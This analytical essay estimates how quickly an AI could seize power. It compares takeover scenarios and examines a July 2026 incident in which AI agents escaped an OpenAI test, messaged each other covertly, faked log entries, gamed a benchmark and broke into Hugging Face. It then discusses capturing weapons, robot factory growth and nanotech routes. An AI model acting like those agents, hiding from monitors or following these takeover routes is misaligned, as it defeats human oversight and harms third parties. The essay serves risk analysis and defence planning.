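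He returned to reversal in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he imagined delegating the world's work to the AI equivalent of 100 billion employees. In his scenario, humans eventually can't undo this because nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world don't want it undone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, for instance, and spend much of it, which gives companies a reason to make what they want. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need of its citizens' consent, and one with automated police has less to fear from a revolt. Remedies can also backfire. Paying everyone a state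 income replaces lost wages, but it makes people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. They call this loss of power effectively irreversible, but don't say how many years it would take.

The timing condition needs a first sign and a point of no return. It may not mean much here, because there are many signs and none is decisive, as with Iran's gradual nuclear advances. There can still be a deadline, though, as an invented example shows.

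Suppose a government hands a tenth of its work to AI every year for ten years. Taking back each tenth requires six months of hiring and training people, and the country will tolerate at most two years of disruption. The point of no return comes after four years, when reversing course would take the full two years, although humans still do 60% of the work and nobody has seized power. If parliament needs three years to notice the problem, debate it and vote, it has to start by the end of the first year, when AI does only a tenth of the work and the results probably look good.

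The condition therefore still applies, but nobody knows the deadline. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Without those thresholds, a government could track every indicator and still not know whether it had missed the deadline.

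The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios of this kind are unlikely to unfold as written. He argues that the feedback in them only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the mere expectation of superhuman AI could set off conflict and political change before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity.

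If he is right, a response could begin before any particular warning sign, giving people more time than the timing condition suggests. He is less convincing on whether the response would work. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect competitors to displace those who hold out. Jedlička's criticism makes the slide look less certain, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

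### The scenarios side by side

The table lists the scenarios in rough order of total length. Where a writer gives no figure, the entry is inferred from the steps described.

| Scenario | Total time | Hidden part | Visible part before it is too late | Point of no return | Final blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Not given; perhaps days to months | Everything before the strike | None | Someone first runs a dangerous AI with the wrong aims | A second |
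| Sable, direct route | Perhaps a few weeks | Nearly all | Little or none | Not given | Perhaps weeks |
| Bostrom's four phases | Not given; perhaps days to years | Covert preparation, length not given | Little or none | At or before open action | Not given |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2 years 9 months | A few weeks | 3 months | December 2027 | Hours |
| Sable, as written | 3 years | 5 months | Perhaps 6 months, with the wrong culprit | Not dated; probably early in the epidemic | Perhaps weeks |
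| *What failure looks like* | Not given; probably several years or more | AIs' motives, with no separate secret phase | Years of small failures | Society can't recover if many systems fail together | A rapid cascade, or one ignored order |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not given; probably many years | None | The whole process | Unknown | None |

For scenarios that end in a final blow, estimates of how long it takes range from a second to perhaps a few weeks. That variation makes little practical difference to rivals who need months to respond. Estimates of preparation time range from days to several years, or to decades for an AI as patient as the one in the IAI essay, and those differences do matter.

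The governments in the earlier worked example needed two months to respond once they had noticed something. None of the final blows in the table would leave them that long. They would have just about enough time in *AI 2027*, where the safety team notices within weeks, if they chose to use it. In the Sable story they would have several months, but they would spend that time prosecuting the wrong person.

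## Speed in computer networks: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The scenarios so far are invented, so their durations are only as good as the reasoning behind them. A real attack took place in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, for example by running programs) got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody permanently lost control of anything. Both companies published detailed timelines, and outside researchers studied the agents' messages and reasoning, so the intruders and the defenders can be timed separately.

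### Two months of warnings inside OpenAI

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent received a task that needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. While trying to get round the restriction, it found that it could save files on an internal software service that many agents shared. On 12 May another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file. Within a day others were adding notes, so agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating through the service.

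By 26 May some of them had also reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around then, but OpenAI mentions no response. On 26 June, agents taking part in ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

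It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating, although responders had noticed this in June. A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again.

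### Inside Hugging Face

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some are probably impossible, but the main model had learned in training to be extremely persistent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used a new message board from 8 July onwards and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

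The researchers found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. The agents then reasoned that an automated scorer might read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information on how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
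|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine gives the agents confidential data for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop at once |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Agents have held administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run as one system) |
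| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
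| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents went from one command on one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The preparation was much slower, with more than three days between their return to the internet and their first access to confidential data.

The agents also switched tasks quickly. At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. By 06:00 the number of agents joining the attack was climbing rapidly, and by noon hundreds had dropped other projects to take part. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents on the board in this period, and over 90% of them joined. A human organisation of that size would need meetings to change its priorities so completely, and would probably take days.

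### How long the victim took

Hugging Face took just under 58 hours to notice the intruders and shut them out, counting from the first leaked data to the last recorded action, or 46 hours counting from the first command on one of its machines.

Hugging Face hasn't given the hour at which it first noticed the attack, so outsiders can only put limits on how much of that total went to detection and how much to response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". If that means the working week, staff noticed on Monday 13 July, at least 43 hours after the first leak, and then took less than 15 hours to act. Detection would then account for at least about three quarters of the delay.

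The attack fell on a weekend, which may have slowed the response. Hugging Face afterwards arranged for serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The volume of evidence also slowed the response. The agents carried out about 17,600 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a company summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's engineers, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, explain that the few successful steps were hard to pick out among thousands of failures spread over several systems.

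Some of Hugging Face's defences did produce signals during the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that nobody gave those signals a high enough priority, so they weren't connected while the attack was running. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security chiefs, says on the website of the training organisation SANS that the early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. Detection time was therefore mostly the time it took to recognise that many small events were related. Hugging Face eventually detected the attack with a system that uses language models to link such events.

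Hugging Face could act without knowing who was attacking it. It revoked credentials, closed the entry points and asked Modal, a cloud provider, to shut the agents out of a customer's machine that they were using as a base. It learned who was responsible a week later, from the attacking side. The clean-up was far larger than the lockout. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't tell stray benchmark code from malicious software.

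Hugging Face was also lucky that most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than 36 hours before the company cut off the rest. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but nobody has identified it. Hugging Face therefore faced a much weaker attack by the end, and its 58 hours might not have been enough to stop all 700 agents.

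### How long the developer took

OpenAI's times depend heavily on which event starts the clock. The table gives two of them beside Hugging Face's.

| Defender and event | Clock starts | First noticed | First effective action | Detection time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July attack | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | Probably over 43 hours | Probably under 15 hours |
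| OpenAI, June takeover of its service | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | 5 July | Under 28 hours | 8 days |
| OpenAI, July attack on Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 7 hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |

In June OpenAI detected the problem quickly but responded slowly, and in July it was slow to detect and quick to respond. Staff knew within about a day in June that agents were misusing the service and which test the agents came from. The delay was mostly due to their judgment that the run could go on, which faster detection would not have changed.

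The eight-day figure for July makes OpenAI look better than it should, because its monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which agents from a different internal model had pushed further using material the first group had left behind. While investigating that intrusion, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them, and that is how OpenAI learned that it was the source. Without the second intrusion, the first might have stayed unattributed for much longer.

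The agents also kept working while OpenAI responded. Between the alert and the first shutdowns five and a half hours later, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted just before 1 a.m. the next day.

Turning everything off took far longer. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything using that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version from the same family that it had missed. This was close to the easiest shutdown a developer could face, because OpenAI controlled the models and needed no legal authority to switch them off. OpenAI is the only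 source for these later dates, because the remit of Wijk and colleagues ended on 13 July.

### Why the victim was faster

Hugging Face was watching systems where any intruder was unwelcome, while OpenAI was watching a hacking test in which agents were supposed to attack things, so signs of an attack had an innocent explanation. The June responders linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym, which may well have reassured them. The same problem would arise if an AI tried to seize power after its developer had authorised it to do security work or military planning, because its early moves would look like part of its job.

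OpenAI also already monitored the written reasoning of its models, but mainly for agents that its own staff used for coding, and it hadn't extended this to research runs. Anyone reading the reasoning from those runs would have seen clear evidence, because the agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the scope of their task, and carried on.

The third difference is what each company had to work out. Hugging Face only had to detect an intruder and remove it. OpenAI had to recognise that a publicly known attack on another company had come from inside OpenAI. On 17 July it had Hugging Face's disclosure, which described an autonomous AI system apparently built on a security research tool, but it enquired only as a customer. In a power grab, the party best placed to switch the AI off may similarly be among the last to realise that this is necessary.

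OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models in training and evaluation, and aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, the pause would have come within an hour of the alert instead of five and a half hours after it.

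The second rule matters more for what went wrong in June, when responders didn't think they had a reason to stop the run. They now have to stop a run unless they have a reason to let it continue. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people still have to order it, and the company is still developing a system that would end runs when nobody answers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate knowing what to look for.

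### Ordinary intrusions and the Slammer worm

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports each year how long intruders had been inside a network before anyone noticed. *M-Trends 2026* gives a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Hugging Face noticed its intruder much sooner than that, and OpenAI's eight days in July were also below the median.

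Figures like these cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so an attack that nobody ever notices doesn't affect the median. They can miss activity like that of OpenAI's agents. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that the agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it as another message board, and that independent researchers made this public only on 4 September. Somebody may have noticed earlier without saying so.

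Intruders move much faster than defenders notice them. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first foothold to its first move to another machine. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, down from 48 the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. The 14-day median time to detection is about 700 times as long as the average breakout time. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two companies study different cases and one reports a median, the other an average.

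OpenAI's agents were not especially quick by this standard. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 and had confirmed control of several machines by 17:58, nearly two hours later. The comparison is loose, since they got into the other machines by repeating the original attack rather than by spreading from the first. They differed from human criminals in how many routes they tried at once and how long they kept going. Human criminals already move faster than most defenders, so an AI trying to seize power through computer networks wouldn't need superhuman speed to do so.

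The extreme case is the Slammer worm of 25 January 2003, a tiny program that copied itself between Microsoft database servers. David Moore and colleagues, in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), calculated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000. Reaching that number from one machine takes about 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at the initial rate, but the worm slowed down as it clogged the networks it was using.

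Slammer had nearly finished spreading after about 10 minutes, too soon for any human response to matter, and a 30-minute alert would have come 20 minutes too late. The worm contributed to cancelled flights and broken cash machines, but it gave nobody lasting power. It carried no instructions beyond copying itself and stayed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed it. Network operators could block its traffic with a simple filter. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, and servers that had installed it were safe however fast the worm spread.

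Slammer and the Hugging Face attack show that spreading through a network is different from taking control of it. Slammer spread almost everywhere in minutes but controlled nothing. The agents in the Hugging Face attack moved more slowly, but they could read databases, copy source code and create accounts on the systems they reached. A network takeover would need to combine Slammer's speed with the agents' control. It would also need to prevent defenders from disconnecting the machines and starting again, which is how they responded in 2003 and 2026.

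### From cheating to seizing power

A real power grab would probably be harder to catch than this attack, because the agents here made little effort to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in faking some entries, but these agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely wrote about avoiding human attention. They left tens of thousands of messages in shared storage, and their traffic caused the outage that finally prompted a serious response on 5 July. An AI trying to seize power would have strong reason to stay quiet, and a quiet version of this attack might have lasted for weeks.

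That finding has a weakness. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading. They acknowledge that those agents made errors and that they couldn't rule out deception. This method would be most likely to miss more careful concealment, if there was any.

However, OpenAI had deliberately turned off some protections to measure what the models could do. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's ordinary users get. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often a released product would do this. It is better evidence about rogue AI, because a developer's most capable and least restricted model is usually one it is still testing, as in this case.

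The largest difference between this attack and a seizure of power is that nothing irreversible happened. The agents held administrative access to another company's systems for more than a day and used it to look for clues about a test score. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, they had no fallback. One agent mistook the resulting errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. The point of no return in the timing condition never arrived, so Hugging Face could take 58 hours or 580 and still win, though the longer response would have allowed more damage. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

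If the agents had instead wanted to survive the lockout, they could have started copying programs and credentials elsewhere from about the evening of 11 July, when they had the access they needed. Hugging Face could have removed them from its own systems without affecting the copies. The owner of each new system would have had to notice the intrusion, decide what to do and act, so the defence would have taken as long as the slowest organisation. OpenAI took ten days to find every running version of a model on its own machines, even without resistance.

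In *AI 2027* the takeover window is about three months, so even OpenAI's eight and a half days from first leak to first shutdown would leave plenty of time. In the earlier hypothetical case of a company whose systems lock everyone out over a 48-hour weekend, Hugging Face's 58 hours would be ten hours too long.

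## How long it takes to capture or build physical force

Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out because the agents had no physical means of stopping it. Getting past the point of no return will usually require physical force, or the obedience of people who have it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company of attack helicopters and drones, describes three ways an AI could get one or the other. It could capture weapons that armies already own, manufacture its own, or induce commanders to stand down. He thinks people who worry about AI takeover underestimate how hard each would be.

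### Capturing weapons that already exist

In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026), Omar Khursheed and Alex Turner argue that militaries are already giving AI the capabilities a rogue system would need. Steckler cites their post as a summary of a story several AI safety researchers tell. In Ajeya Cotra's version, which he quotes, an AI company gives its agents more and more work until a rogue group of them controls the company and the development of its next models. By then governments and armies may depend on those models completely, so the AI would already be running military systems and wouldn't have to break into them.

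In that case the seizure could take hours, since an AI that already flew the drones could skip the break-in that OpenAI's agents needed. But the military would first have spent years buying the drones and putting the AI in charge of them.

Steckler replies that the US military has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces. People operate this equipment, which is generally locked up and not connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million of this equipment, and he says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have a human pilot and use narrow AI. Somebody also has to switch on the small ones and load the larger ones onto a catapult.

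An AI that wanted to capture this force would therefore have to wait until the military replaced it, which militaries do slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler's earlier paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), gives a more recent example. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline it had received hundreds. Most were a model that cost roughly $100,000 each and had already performed poorly in Ukraine.

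These examples are good evidence about durable equipment and government purchasing, but weaker evidence about weapons that an army uses up. Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day and makes hundreds of thousands a month, so its stock turns over quickly. One Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. If someone found a reliable way to operate drones without pilots, the new version could probably reach the front within months. The United States can occasionally move fast too. According to Steckler, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees won a contract for an attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

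Before AI controls any weapons, it may also influence what an army does. The US military's Maven system helps to find and process targets. Image recognition raised its capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. The US averaged about 340 strikes a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, so people and aircraft still limited the pace. But nobody can examine a target closely in 17 seconds, so an AI that wanted to mislead its users would have many chances.

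A grabber would not need the whole arsenal either. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Hacking a fraction of a country's military robots might likewise be enough. This weakens the argument from the size of the US arsenal but not the argument from crews and locks, because the helicopters on a remote base could still take off against the robots.

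The disagreement is about whether armies will soon rely on networked weapons that general-purpose AI can operate without crews. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition for speed will eventually push humans out of the loop, but that the shift will take decades. If he is right, an AI could not seize military force this way for a long time. Steckler says a total war with a country like China could speed up this shift. It would lower most of the barriers he lists, because leaders would put more into research and streamline reviews. But he doubts that even a war would quickly solve the shortage of factories and parts, and he thinks it might start too late for the new weapons to matter.

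If a boom in robot manufacturing doubled a country's output of autonomous weapons every year, each year's production would exceed the total from all earlier years of the boom. An army that bought these weapons would be mostly autonomous within a few years, even if it kept its old tanks. How fast an AI could capture enough force therefore depends partly on how fast robots can be built.

### Getting soldiers to stand aside

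People with some legitimate authority can capture physical force faster. A head of state who can already give orders needs enough units to obey and the others to hesitate. The open part of a coup can be over in days. Forethought argues that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group prepare, including with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in a constitution. That preparation could take months or years, and much of it would resemble ordinary politics.

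A rogue AI holds no rank, so it would have to work through people who do. It could threaten or bribe them, or persuade them that it shared their aims. Steckler notes that this works only if the troops under them also comply, which adds many people who might refuse or reveal the plot. This requirement also protects against human plotters, but the protection weakens as machines replace the troops.

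### Building a robot workforce

An AI that can't capture an army could try to build one. Manufacturing currently grows slowly because new factories need workers, which factories can't produce. If AI can operate robots well enough to do factory work, robots can build more robots and more factories. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill call this an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, continue with machines that reproduce themselves, and end with manufacturing that places individual atoms.

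Once each round of robots builds the next, the doubling time determines how fast their number grows. Going from a million robots to a billion, a thousandfold increase, takes almost exactly ten doublings, and going from 10,000 to a million takes 6.6. The table shows how long each would take at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | 10,000 to a million | A million to a billion |
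|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Binder, if the economy avoids fossil fuels | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | Binder, existing American production methods | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from robots' earnings | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 1 month | Illustration | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 1 week | The fast case Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 6.6 weeks | 10 weeks |

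The best-supported estimate is that an automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, derives this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed to make aluminium. He replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow while still supplying all the others. The estimate assumes that the automated economy puts nearly everything it makes back into growth, whereas today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output. If the automated economy reinvested only half, its output would double every 20 months.

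Estimates based on robots' earnings are shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a humanoid robot costing about $100,000 could pay for itself in six months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot, which would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour. The number of robots may not double that quickly, because earnings can buy another robot only if somebody has the factory capacity to make it, and building that capacity takes steel, electricity and more machines. Binder's one-year figure includes those purchases, so it is a better guide once existing factories are at capacity.

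Even his figure applies only after the boom is under way. He expects the first doubling of the economy's total output to take several years, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Robot production starts near zero and reaches tens of millions within a few years, mostly because ordinary factories and human workers build the early ones. If that takes three years and yields 20 million robots, reaching a billion takes another 5.6 doublings, or between eight and nine years in total at one doubling a year.

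*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separately models growth from the human-run robot industry, which it projects to 2050, and growth from androids that help to make androids, which is still hypothetical. In the second part, each android's contribution rises exponentially with the number already in use, minus losses as old ones wear out, so the doubling time shrinks as the population grows. Binder's doubling time stays constant because he assumes that nobody invents anything. The real doubling time could well shrink, since a billion robots would probably improve their own factories. But the model takes its formula from a theory of population growth, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly real factories would improve.

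### What slows the doubling

Construction time is the simplest limit on growth. Suppose machines would double every year if each new one started work at once. If every new factory takes a year to build, the doubling time rises to about 19 months. The increase is less than a year because existing factories keep producing during construction. Binder's own calculation with construction delays gives a similar answer, well under two years.

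Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are a tighter limit at the start. They are needed to make both robots and more machine tools, and Binder expects them to be in short supply. Electricity generation grows slowly because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. In his model, generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Mining is about 1% of output, so even a large rise in mining costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.

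Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that moving enough materials around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, with its fast-growing robot economy, treat the physical world too much like a hackable computer. Binder's tables partly address this objection because they include what industries spend on transport. But the tables describe a working American economy with suppliers all over the world, and a grabber might not have access to those suppliers.

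A shortage of even a cheap part can delay production. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that makes uncrewed ships, told Steckler that some electronic components for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world. His company also competes with data-centre builders for the same engines. According to one manufacturer, American drones without Chinese components can cost a hundred times as much. An average over 402 industries does not show shortages like these, which could easily add a year or two to the early stages.

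The machines also have to work once they are built. Binder mostly avoids this problem by assuming existing designs, but an AI trying to seize power would probably want new weapons, which need testing in the real world. For example, engineers who trained self-driving cars on crash data found that the cars swerved so hard to avoid accidents that they caused more of them. Each cycle of building, failing and fixing takes time, and AI can shorten it with simulation only as far as the simulation is accurate.

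Living things show that fast copying is physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions floating duckweeds that double their mass in under 48 hours and a bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, that can double in under ten minutes. If robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, industry might grow at a similar rate. Engineered machines might do better than living things, because engineers, unlike evolution, can accept a short-term loss for a later gain. But bacteria multiply that fast only while they have plenty of food. At one doubling every ten minutes, a single cell would have more descendants after two days than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the food runs out long before then. Self-copying machines would likewise be limited by their supply of refined metal, finished chips and electricity, which other machines first have to produce.

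### Do you need a billion robots?

An AI would probably not need a billion robots to seize power. That many would roughly replace a large part of the world's workforce, whereas the AI would need only enough force to beat whoever resisted. Better weapons would lower the number further. A few hundred thousand machines could be decisive or useless, depending on whether the opposing army had a way to stop them.

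For states, production relative to rivals matters more than total production. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If a country that makes a quarter of the world's goods starts doubling its production every year, and the rest of the world stays flat for two years and then grows at the same rate, the country ends up with 57% of world production and keeps that share. With a one-year head start it gets 40%. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world this way, and whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can build faster. The country could do all of this legally and openly, and its rivals would have years to respond, mainly by building their own factories.

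A rogue AI doesn't have a country, so it would need to own factories through companies, take over existing automated ones, or get people to do the work. Its robot production might not stand out if everyone else were building robots too, but if nobody else were, a large private robot industry would be easy to detect and bomb.

### Shortcuts through biology and nanotechnology

The microscopic self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, which he has called "diamondoid bacteria", would avoid nearly all of this. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase. The nearest real research titotal identified aimed to build diamond-like structures by pushing atoms into place with a tiny tool, instead of letting molecules react at random in a liquid.

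The Nanofactory Collaboration began this work in the early 2000s. It hoped to have commercial nanofactories, which would build products molecule by molecule, by 2030. In one of its simulations, a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and pulls away. This is difficult because, at this scale, the atoms have to be stuck to the tool and then torn off. The tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five with a germanium tip, and every time with a silicon tip. A later paper reported that the germanium tool always worked, but titotal doubts this.

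The collaboration's one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant surface atom by atom, so the experimenters couldn't have told whether they had succeeded. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The blogger titotal guessed from this history that such nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

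AI could speed that up, but titotal thinks experiments would slow it down. Chemists have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed, and an accurate simulation of a chemical reaction can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, and AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent, learned the game in a day because its rules were already known exactly. People would also have a good chance of noticing an AI that did its experiments in human laboratories.

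Several readers objected that the essay leaves out the case Yudkowsky cares about. It explicitly assumes no intelligence explosion in the next decade or so, and his argument starts from one. The essay is also out of date on what AI can do. In 2023 AI helped titotal mainly with programming and paperwork, but it has since produced original proofs of long-open problems in mathematics. Checking a proof needs no laboratory, so these proofs are weak evidence about how soon an AI could do without experiments. Nobody knows how many of the missing facts a vastly superhuman AI could work out from existing data. The preparation might take weeks if it could work out nearly all of them, but years seems more likely if it had to run thousands of experiments. One reader pointed out that a patient AI might accept the longer wait if nobody was looking.

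Others replied that the diamond isn't essential, because engineered bacteria could be used instead. Cells already copy themselves, so nobody has to invent a self-copying machine. *grey goo is unlikely* makes a related argument from chemistry, that placing atoms precisely takes a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms to guide the reaction, much like an enzyme. A practical nanomachine might therefore resemble a living cell and share its weaknesses.

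One reader argued that people should lower their confidence somewhat when a much-repeated mechanism fails and its defenders switch to another. That seems fair, but the adjustment should be modest, because the biological version is more plausible than the diamond one. An engineered organism might kill a great many people, but it can't replace industry, including work such as repairing power lines.

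### Keeping the lights on

An AI that killed everyone would need machines to generate electricity, maintain the grid and eventually make new chips. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* treats this as the central requirement. An AI that kept people alive could rule without robots by making them do this work.

The essay imagines an AI that secretly gains control of one country through human figureheads, builds its robots there and only then attacks. It guesses that the building might take around a year, with chip factories as the hardest part. That looks too fast, because the essay also says the infrastructure must grow to about the size of the world economy. A country with 5% of world output would need 4.3 doublings to reach that size. Doing this in a year would require a doubling every 2.8 months, about four times as fast as Binder's estimate.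 At one doubling a year, the buildup would take more than four years, in a country that foreign governments were watching.

The AI might manage with much less. It could run on its existing chips until they wore out, so it would need reliable electricity immediately but chip factories only some years later. That would let it act sooner, at the risk of never getting the factories to work. But even a few tasks that still needed humans could delay it for a long time. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That would hardly limit an economy with people in it, but an AI that had killed everyone would have nobody to do the remaining tasks.

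### Fast routes and visible routes

The times in this table assume that the AI can already do the work involved.

| Route | Preparation | Final seizure | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture crewed, offline forces | Decades, while armies replace them | Not possible until then | Military purchases |
| Capture networked, autonomous forces | Years; perhaps less in a major war | Hours to days | Purchases are visible, the AI's aims are not |
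| Coup by people using AI | Months to years | Days | Political, and easy to explain away |
| Robot economy with existing methods | About four to ten years | Depends on the resistance | Factories, power stations, mines |
| Robot economy that doubles monthly | Under a year, once robots build robots | Depends on the resistance | The same, with less time to respond |
| Nanotechnology or engineered biology | Weeks if few experiments are needed, otherwise years or decades | Possibly hours | Few, mostly in laboratories |

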